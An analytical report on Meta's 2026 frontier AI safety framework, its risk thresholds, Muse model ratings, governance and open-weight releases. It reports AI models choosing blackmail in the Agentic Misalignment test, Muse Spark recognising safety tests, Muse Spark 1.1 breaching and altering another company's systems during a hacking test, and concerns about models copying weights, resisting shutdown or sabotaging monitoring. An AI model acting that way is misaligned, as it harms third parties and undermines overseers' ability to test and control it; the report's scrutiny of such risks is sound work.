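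The 50% limit is also hard to defend. In Agentic Misalignment, the blackmail test, the original Muse Spark took the harmful action in 47.7% of cases, just under the limit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed, at 51.4%.

Meta published the limit a day before launching Muse Spark, so it had probably already seen the model's score. This does not prove that Meta chose the limit to fit the model. But a limit is more convincing when a company sets it before testing the model and explains why it is safe, and Meta did not explain why this one is.

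### Would Meta still stop development?

Under the Seoul text, a company must not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards can keep the risk below its threshold. The explanation elsewhere in Meta's framework is stricter than the phrase "develop with mitigations", which sounds like a retreat from that promise.

Meta writes that it will continue developing a critical model only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It adds that the security a critical model requires is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more people to work with the model.

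The table of thresholds is vaguer than the main text. It allows development if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", but doesn't define those levels. If Meta relied on that phrase alone, it could justify continuing development in more cases than the main text allows.

Meta also removed the procedure that let it add a new threat scenario after a model reached the critical threshold and then lower the model's rating. Meta can still revise the framework and reassess a model, but the framework no longer prescribes this, so the promise to stop is somewhat harder to get around.

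**The 2026 framework still meets the Seoul promise on stopping, though less clearly than it should.** Under the 2025 version, Meta had to pause first and then investigate. Under the new version, the decision to stop depends more on whether Meta's own officials consider the safeguards good enough.

No public case has tested this promise. Meta has published no rating above "high" for its Muse Spark models. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, as saying in September that Meta had "not yet had to pause" work over safety concerns and had increased its investment in safety and alignment.

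### What reasons did Meta give?

In its change log, Meta disclosed the changes to the measures for high and critical risk but gave no reasons for them. Yet Meta says in the framework that updates will include a justification, recorded in that log.

Meta defended the new version as a whole in an accompanying article, calling the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and arguing that safety work had to keep pace with more capable models. This helps explain why Meta added loss of control and preparedness reports. But the article does not mention that Meta had removed "do not release" and "stop development", so its readers would have learned about the stricter rules but not the looser ones.

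**Meta made its changes public, as it promised in Seoul, but did not keep its promise to explain them**, at least for the two that loosened the framework most. It could have given a reasonable explanation. The old rules suited a company that published its models' weights, because safeguards are weak once anyone can download a model. Muse Spark runs on Meta's servers, where filters and monitoring can be more effective, so a ban on releasing high-risk models makes less sense.

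### How Meta rated the Muse models

Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control. It judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be moderate or lower in all three areas and released the model in its own products. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* reached the same overall conclusion for Contemplating mode.

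The decision on Muse Spark mostly followed the new procedure. Meta reports that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk were the main decision-makers on its risk thresholds, working with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. Meta tested the model at intervals during training and again before launch. After preliminary tests, it also gave a small share of users early versions with chemical and biological safeguards turned on.

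Those early versions almost certainly reached users before 7 April, while the 2025 framework was still in force. This may not have been a breach, since the 2025 framework also let Meta reduce a model's risk with safeguards. But Meta says the early deployments followed the provisions of the new framework, and the 2025 framework had no such provisions.

The 75% rule worked as intended for hacking. Muse Spark solved 79% of the puzzles on Cybench, a public benchmark, within ten tries, which triggered harder tests. It completed none of the full attack scenarios, which supports Meta's rating of moderate or lower.

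Muse Spark 1.1 came closer to high risk. Meta reports that the model solved 97% of the same puzzles within ten tries. On the harder tests, it completed only one full attack and produced only a few working exploits. Meta's examples of high-risk results include completing one realistic network attack without setting off an alarm and producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

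It is unclear whether Muse Spark 1.1 met either example. The framework requires reliable success, and one successful attack in 200 attempts is not reliable. The exploit test also provided the model with flaws that people had already found. Meta decided it could not rule out a high rating for hacking, so it took the cautious option of applying safeguards as if the model had one.

Meta's rating for loss of control is defensible but harder to assess, because it relies partly on the kind of test that the model might recognise. The framework lists recognising tests among the abilities that could make safety testing unreliable, and Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. For a higher rating, the model must also be able to change its performance substantially when it recognises a test, and Meta found little sign of this in its tests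 of dangerous abilities.

### Where the reports fall short

Meta promised that its preparedness reports would document what it learned from giving people early access to a model. In the governance section of the Muse Spark report, Meta describes the early deployments but promises to report any relevant incidents and monitoring results for *future* models. The equivalent section for Muse Spark 1.1 also mentions early access but gives no findings.

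A more important gap concerns jailbreaks. Under the framework, Meta should assume that attackers use state-of-the-art methods, including automated jailbreaks. In the Muse Spark 1.1 report, Meta gives results for attackers who seek help with hacking and adapt to the model's answers, but for chemical and biological weapons it gives results only for a "typical static" set of attacks.

The system did well against those fixed attacks, refusing 96.8% of dangerous biology requests when Meta added jailbreaks, far above the 40% minimum. But people who want to build a weapon can keep changing their approach, and biology is the area where Meta was most certain that the model needed safeguards. Meta may have run adaptive tests privately, and it has good reason to keep some safeguards secret, but publishing a single success rate would reveal very little about how they work.

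### Muse Spark 1.1 under the 2025 rules

Meta might not have rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk under the 2025 framework, because its uplift could look small when rivals' models were available. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59.0% on CyberGym, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic reported 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who already had access to either rival model might gain little from Meta's.

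The same argument applies to weapons, because an open model that anyone could download had done about as well as the original Muse Spark on Meta's bottleneck tasks. Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added no significant uplift, rated it moderate, and released it without safeguards against these threats. The 2026 framework makes that argument much harder to make, because a model can be a material factor in an attack even if another model could have provided the same help.

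If Meta had still rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk under the 2025 version, it would have had to limit access to a core research team until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Meta could then have released the model, so it would probably have made the same decision under either version. The new version makes the reasoning more transparent. A model keeps its high rating and Meta reports the remaining risk separately, so readers can see how much depends on the safeguards.

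It is also unclear whether the old ban covered Meta's own products. The 2025 glossary uses "externally" for models that Meta gives to outside partners or publishes, and "closed deployment" for models used in its products. On that reading, Meta could have put a high-risk model in Meta AI without breaking its promise not to release one externally. However, the glossary also counts closed deployment as a form of release, and the rule was headed "Do not release". The rule also limited access to a core research team, which would make little sense for a model that the public was using.

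Meta also sells outside developers access to Muse Spark 1.1 through its servers, without giving them the weights. The 2025 framework has no category for this kind of access. The 2026 version sets out tests specifically for it.

### Why the same safeguards would not survive an open release

To safeguard Muse Spark, Meta filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and added further protections around the model in its products. Meta also monitors use over time, which can reveal someone who seeks help with a weapon through a series of harmless-looking requests.

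If Meta published the weights, only the first two layers, data filtering and refusal training, would come with them, and users could train away the refusals. Data filtering is harder to undo, because removing the refusals does not restore the missing knowledge. But Muse Spark was high risk even with filtered data, so filtering was not enough.

The 2026 framework requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain the model before an open release. Meta must also train the model on the dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most that an attacker could get from it. Meta did not test malicious retraining for Muse Spark.

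The "moderate or lower" rating therefore applies only to the model on Meta's servers. To publish the weights, Meta would have to update its preparedness report and show that the risk stayed moderate without most of the current safeguards. Showing this would be very difficult for a model with Muse Spark's abilities.

### The promises Meta added

In the 2026 framework, Meta made several promises that go beyond testing and release. It gave no deadlines for most of them.

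Meta promised to publish a **model spec** describing how its models should behave, including how they should respond to being shut down. It would then test each model against the spec and report the results. Meta does not appear to have published a spec yet, but it used an internal version to assess Muse Spark, so the main remaining step is to release it. Until then, outsiders can see some of the results but not the full spec.

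**Internal-use risk reports.** A powerful model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, for example by sabotaging the monitoring of other models inside the company. Meta promised to assess this risk regularly and send summaries to the relevant authorities "as appropriate". California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state such summaries, normally every three months. The public can't verify whether Meta has kept its promise, because it promised the summaries only to officials.

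Meta has a whistleblower policy. In April 2026, it said it was also developing a protocol that would let employees report suspected violations of the framework anonymously and protect them from retaliation.

The planned protocol would send every report to Meta's internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This is a weakness because the last two approve releases, so an employee who thought they had approved one improperly would have to report the decision to the people who made it. Anonymity helps, but in a small team the details of a complaint can identify its author. Meta could fix this by sending such complaints to a board committee instead.

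### The breach during testing

Meta also promised to update a preparedness report promptly if something materially changed its risk assessment, such as a model's involvement in a major incident.

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that its AI model had breached another company during Irregular's hacking test. The Information reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also altered the other company's internal systems, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*.

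This looks like the kind of incident Meta had in mind. Meta could argue that the incident changed nothing, because it had already treated the model as a possible high risk for hacking. But Meta had rated the model's risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, and readers of the report would want to know whether the model understood that its target was real. It is unclear whether Meta updated the report.

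Two days after the disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask whether the teams behind the test had followed all of Meta's approval and risk-assessment procedures, and who could authorise running a model with weaker safeguards. She also asked Meta to describe its tests for models that copy their weights or resist being shut down, and requested answers by 7 September. Full answers would show more about how Meta applies its rules internally than its preparedness reports do.

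### Who has the authority and the staff?

In paragraph VI of the Seoul text, Meta promised to assign responsibility for its framework and provide enough resources to carry it out. The 2026 version of the framework is a clear improvement in assigning responsibility. The Director of Alignment and Risk manages the assessments, safeguards and reports. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must provide enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work.

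But the Chief AI Officer also leads the effort to build the models, so the same person is responsible for both a launch and any safety test that might delay it. The director reports to that officer and is therefore not an independent check. The framework also gives the board oversight of compliance and describes an internal governance team that reviews risk management, but it does not specify that either can veto a release.

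Meta does not publish the size or budget of its safety teams. The length and detail of the Muse reports show that Meta has put substantial work into testing, but not whether the safety teams have enough people or what happens when they disagree with a launch date.

Reports from 2025 raised doubts about Meta's wider system for reviewing risks. In May, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and societal risks and was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

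The American privacy group EPIC criticised the change in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, citing failures in Meta's existing AI products, such as chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists and users who did not realise that their sensitive questions to Meta AI were public. These examples show that Meta was already missing or accepting serious problems, but not that automated reviews would miss more of them, since a well-designed system might apply simple rules more consistently than people do.

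In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had also cut jobs among the staff who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks. Meta said that it was restructuring because its programme had matured, and that it would maintain high compliance standards.

These were mainly reviews of ordinary products, so the cuts do not show that Meta reduced its testing for weapons or loss of control. But the 2026 framework cites the company-wide launch review as one of the checks that hold Meta to its rules. If that review now has fewer people and more automation, the check may be weaker than the framework suggests. Meta also launched the Muse agent in September 2026 while engineers were still repairing serious security flaws, which seems inconsistent with the framework's claim that Meta verifies its safeguards before every launch.

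**Meta met the part of paragraph VI on responsibility when it named the two officials in 2026. Outsiders cannot verify whether it has provided enough resources.** Staff numbers alone would not show whether the resources are enough, but Meta could publish how many people work on severe risks and whether they have ever delayed a release.

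## Which promises did Meta read in a way that suited open release?

Meta interpreted the White House pledge on information sharing loosely to fit its practice of publishing models. It also cited scrutiny by unpaid contributors as part of its response to the pledge to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It didn't need a loose interpretation of the pledge on securing model weights, because the wording already allowed for open release.

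Meta's October 2023 statement to the UK government is the best evidence of how it understood the White House pledges, which it had signed three months earlier. Before the AI Safety Summit, the UK asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, six of which matched the pledges.

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published alongside the companies' statements, offers a stricter reading of most of the pledges. Officials described it as a menu of possible practices, not as policy, so Meta had no duty to follow it.

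The table sets out four readings from Meta's statement and a fifth from its 2025 safety framework.

| Subject | Wording of the promise | Meta's reading | Stricter reading | Does the text permit Meta's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights | Meta will protect unreleased frontier weights | Protect them immediately, and weigh security before any release | Yes |
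| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing information on risks among companies and governments | Publish documents with Llama 2 | Also tell governments and other companies what the public doesn't know | Barely |
| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI to an existing bug bounty | Provide reporting channels and rely partly on open-source contributors | Reward reports of dangerous behaviour | Only because Meta also had a bug bounty |
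| Monitoring for misuse | None (the UK asked about it) | "See response above" | Look for misuse and act on it | No promise to break |
| Transparency (Seoul, paragraph VII) | Tell the public how the company carries out its commitments | Share weights, papers and model cards | Report on tests, thresholds and decisions | Only if the reports are good enough without the weights |

### The pledge on weights left room for open release

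The third White House pledge protects weights only until a company releases them. This was probably a compromise. Meta had released Llama 2 three days before the ceremony, so it would hardly have signed a text that ruled out open release. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the seven companies differed widely on open release and that the announcement gave no details on how to decide whether to publish a model's weights. It also left out how red-teaming results should affect that decision.

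In its statement to the UK, Meta limited its promises to unreleased weights of frontier models, a limit taken from the pledge itself. It also wrote most of the promises in the future tense, which is harder to defend because the White House text describes the commitments as ones that companies "are making immediately".

Meta could reply that the pledge is written in the future tense (companies "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property). It could add that the pledge did not yet apply because Meta had no model beyond the industry frontier.

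Meta's reading of this pledge is fair. The pledge is only to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", and Meta sanctioned the release of Llama 2. A stricter reading would also require Meta to show that it had considered the security risks before it published a model, but that condition appears only in the White House fact sheet. Meta's reading does leave the biggest security decision about an open model to the company alone.

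### Does publishing a paper count as sharing information?

When the UK asked about information sharing, Meta quoted the second White House pledge and listed what it had published with Llama 2: a launch page, a guide to responsible use, a licence with a list of forbidden uses, a research paper and a model card. It said these would help "developers, researchers, and policymakers" understand the model. It did not mention sharing anything privately with governments or other companies.

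There is a reasonable case for this reading. The pledge commits companies only to "work toward" sharing, and it does not require the information to be secret. The fact sheet adds civil society and academia to the audience, and publishing is the practical way to reach them all. A public paper also reaches every government at once, including those with no relationship with Meta. And Llama 2 was so far behind GPT-4 that Meta may have had little to warn anyone about.

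The case against counting Meta's public documents toward the second pledge is stronger. The sixth pledge already covers public reports, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta no credit for those documents under the second. The second pledge also covers dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and a company often shouldn't publish the details of either.

When Meta tells a government matters even more. Suppose testers find, a month before an open release, that a model can help with a step in making a pathogen. If Meta tells a government privately at that point, officials can ask it to delay the release, but if they first learn of the finding from a paper on release day, thousands of people may already have the weights.

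The UK's document describes a process that would avoid this problem. A company would give the government an outline of the model and its expected risks before training, update the outline during training if the risks changed, and provide full information at deployment. The public would get a shorter version without sensitive details. This process goes well beyond the White House wording, but it shows how companies could share information with governments in practice.

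Meta's reading stretches the pledge without clearly breaking it. In a rapid review of six companies' statements, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found that none did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities.

### Why open-source contributors don't replace a bounty

In its answer on outside reports of flaws, Meta cited its reporting channels and also argued for openness, writing that it could find and reduce risks more quickly with "thousands of open source contributors" working on open AI systems. It added that not every model was suitable for an open licence.

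Unlike users of a closed model, contributors can examine the weights directly, retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and run thousands of tests without an account that Meta could suspend. They may also publish what they find without asking Meta.

However, Meta pledged to "incent" people to discover and report flaws, and access to a model doesn't reward anyone for reporting them. Most contributors want to make the model faster or adapt it to their own work, and those who find a dangerous failure have no particular reason to tell Meta first. A company can use a bounty to direct attention to the most serious flaws, and can pay only those who keep them private until it has responded.

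Meta could have made a better argument. The UK's document says companies can't simply apply the bug bounty model to AI models, because it is hard to define in advance what counts as a flaw and often unclear how to fix one. This is a good reason to design a different kind of reward. The document also suggests that a reporting process could accept jailbreaks, opportunities for misuse and evidence of bias, a much wider range than Meta's bounty covers.

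Relying on the contributors instead would therefore not fulfill the pledge. This doesn't affect whether Meta kept it, because the company had added generative AI to its existing bug bounty.

### "See response above"

Meta's entire answer on monitoring for misuse after release was "See response above", which referred to its answer on reporting flaws. So the monitoring it described depended on other people noticing misuse and telling Meta.

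The UK described a more active kind of monitoring, in which a company would filter requests and answers, keep logs, restrict suspicious accounts, publish figures on patterns of misuse and prepare to withdraw a model in an emergency. Officials accepted that a company that publishes its weights can't use many of these methods, but suggested that it could still try to enforce its licence. Meta had a licence and an address for reporting violations, but it didn't describe how it would investigate a report or what it would do about someone who ignored the rules.

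Meta's short answer is harder to excuse for the products it ran itself. In the same statement, Meta wrote that it used "automated technology and people" to review conversations with its AI, partly to keep personal information out of answers. It therefore had some ability to watch for misuse, but it did not say whether it reviewed conversations for that purpose.

**Meta broke no White House pledge here, because none of the eight covers monitoring for misuse.** The UK listed such monitoring as a measure beyond what companies had promised in July. Still, the answer shows that the question was a poor fit for a company whose main model ran on other people's computers. Meta's 2025 framework lists better ways of monitoring open models after release as a subject for future research, which suggests that Meta did not yet consider its existing methods good enough.

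### How reviewers judged the statement

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, compared each company's statement with 42 practices in the UK's document. They gave two points for clearly meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it. Meta came last:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
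| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Meta did well on research into AI risks. It lost most of its points on weight security and on preventing and monitoring misuse, and the researchers linked both to its support for open release. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta as a measure of how well it kept its promises, because some of the scored practices are impossible for an open developer and the White House commitments did not require them. But Meta also ran closed AI products in 2023 and could have described how it monitored them.

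The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) also put Meta last. MIRI wants an indefinite halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI and thinks that publishing weights already does more harm than good, so its low opinion of Meta is unsurprising. Matthew Gray, one of the two reviewers, summed up Meta's approach as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points." That fairly describes Meta's answer on misuse, but it fits the answer on weights less well, since there Meta mostly repeated the wording of the pledge.

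### Are open weights a form of transparency?

In the transparency section of its 2025 framework, Meta said that a key benefit of sharing weights, papers and model cards is a better understanding of how models work. It also argued that open release lets the wider community assess a model's abilities independently.

Outside testing is the strongest part of Meta's case for openness. A company can leave an embarrassing test out of its report, but it can't stop people from running that test on a model they have downloaded. They can also repeat the company's own tests. Researchers can do some of this through a company's servers, but the company can change the model between tests or limit what they do with it.

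However, paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments is about how a company carries out its promises, and most of that cannot be learned from a model's weights. Someone who downloads Llama 4 can measure its knowledge of virology, but cannot find out whether Meta did so before release, what result would have stopped the release or who made the decision. Independent tests of an open model also usually come after its release, when a bad result can no longer prevent it.

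Meta also promised papers and model cards, so it did not present weights as a complete substitute for other disclosure. But when it released Llama 4 two months later, it published the weights and almost no results from its tests for severe risks. Outsiders could use the weights to run their own tests, but not to learn what Meta's tests had found.

Meta changed this passage in its 2026 framework. The list of things it shares now puts preparedness reports before weights, and Meta shares weights only where doing so is consistent with the framework. Meta also dropped its stated intention to "continue to openly release models". The framework now requires a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, so under Meta's own rules the weights can no longer replace a report.

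### How strong is Meta's defence?

Meta was not the only signatory to publish weights. The *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), names Google, Microsoft and Stability AI alongside Meta as developers of open models, and all four signed the White House commitments. The report adds that such companies did not always open their most advanced models, and Meta relied on open release more than the others did in 2023. Still, the list supports Meta's view that the commitments were compatible with open release.

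It is less clear whether governments accepted Meta's other readings. A lack of public objections would prove little, because officials could have objected privately and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the pledges.

The US government published its position on open weights on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. President Biden's 2023 executive order had asked for a study of their risks and benefits, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024) quotes Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce, as saying, "We recognize the importance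 of open systems."

NTIA's approach supports Meta's decision to publish models, but not Meta's reading of the information-sharing pledge. If anything, it makes private sharing more important, because a government that monitors risks instead of restricting models needs early information about those risks. NTIA warned that evidence of a dangerous ability might emerge only after someone had developed or released a model with it. It suggested encouraging audits and disclosures from developers, and requiring them if appropriate.

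NTIA also recommended judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond what people can already do with other technology, including closed models. Meta made a similar comparison in its 2025 framework, which considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. But NTIA applied the idea to government policy across many models, and did not suggest that a company could use it to avoid reporting a danger.

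European rules give Meta less leeway. The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act does not cover frontier models, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing a frontier model's weights would therefore not free Meta from the Act's duties.

### From closed Muse models back to open ones

When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, several of these arguments no longer applied to its main models. Meta could watch for misuse on its own servers, so it could no longer use the difficulty of monitoring other people's computers as an excuse. It also could not cite downloadable weights as a form of transparency, and outsiders could no longer inspect the model without Meta's permission.

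Meta's public reports were also far more detailed in this period. Meta may have felt that it owed the public a fuller account because it kept the weights closed, but California's new reporting law and Meta's new leadership are equally plausible explanations.

Meta's closed period was short. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Scott (2026) reported that Zuckerberg used the launch to push for changes to US policy on open-weight models. Constantin wrote that in early September Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3.

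Six weeks later, Meta published a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated 15 October, gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta built the model for coding and carrying out tasks, and says it can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. An image file name on the page suggests that the model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

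This brings back most of the old questions:

- **Information sharing:** A private warning to a government would have been most useful before 15 October.
- **Outside reports of flaws:** Meta can again point to the scrutiny of outsiders, who can test this model without an account.
- **Monitoring for misuse:** Meta cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.
- **Weight security:** The pledge no longer covers these weights, though it still applies to Meta's unreleased ones.

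Meta has less freedom to interpret its 2026 framework than the White House text, because the framework is more specific. It defines frontier AI to include any model likely to be at least as advanced as an earlier model that Meta found could, without safeguards, substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta found that the original Muse Spark could do so through chemical and biological risks. If Muse Spark Open is at least as advanced, the framework applies to it, even though Meta had released the more powerful Muse Wonder three days earlier.

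Meta would then have to publish a preparedness report and show that the remaining risk was moderate or lower without most of the safeguards that protect the closed versions.
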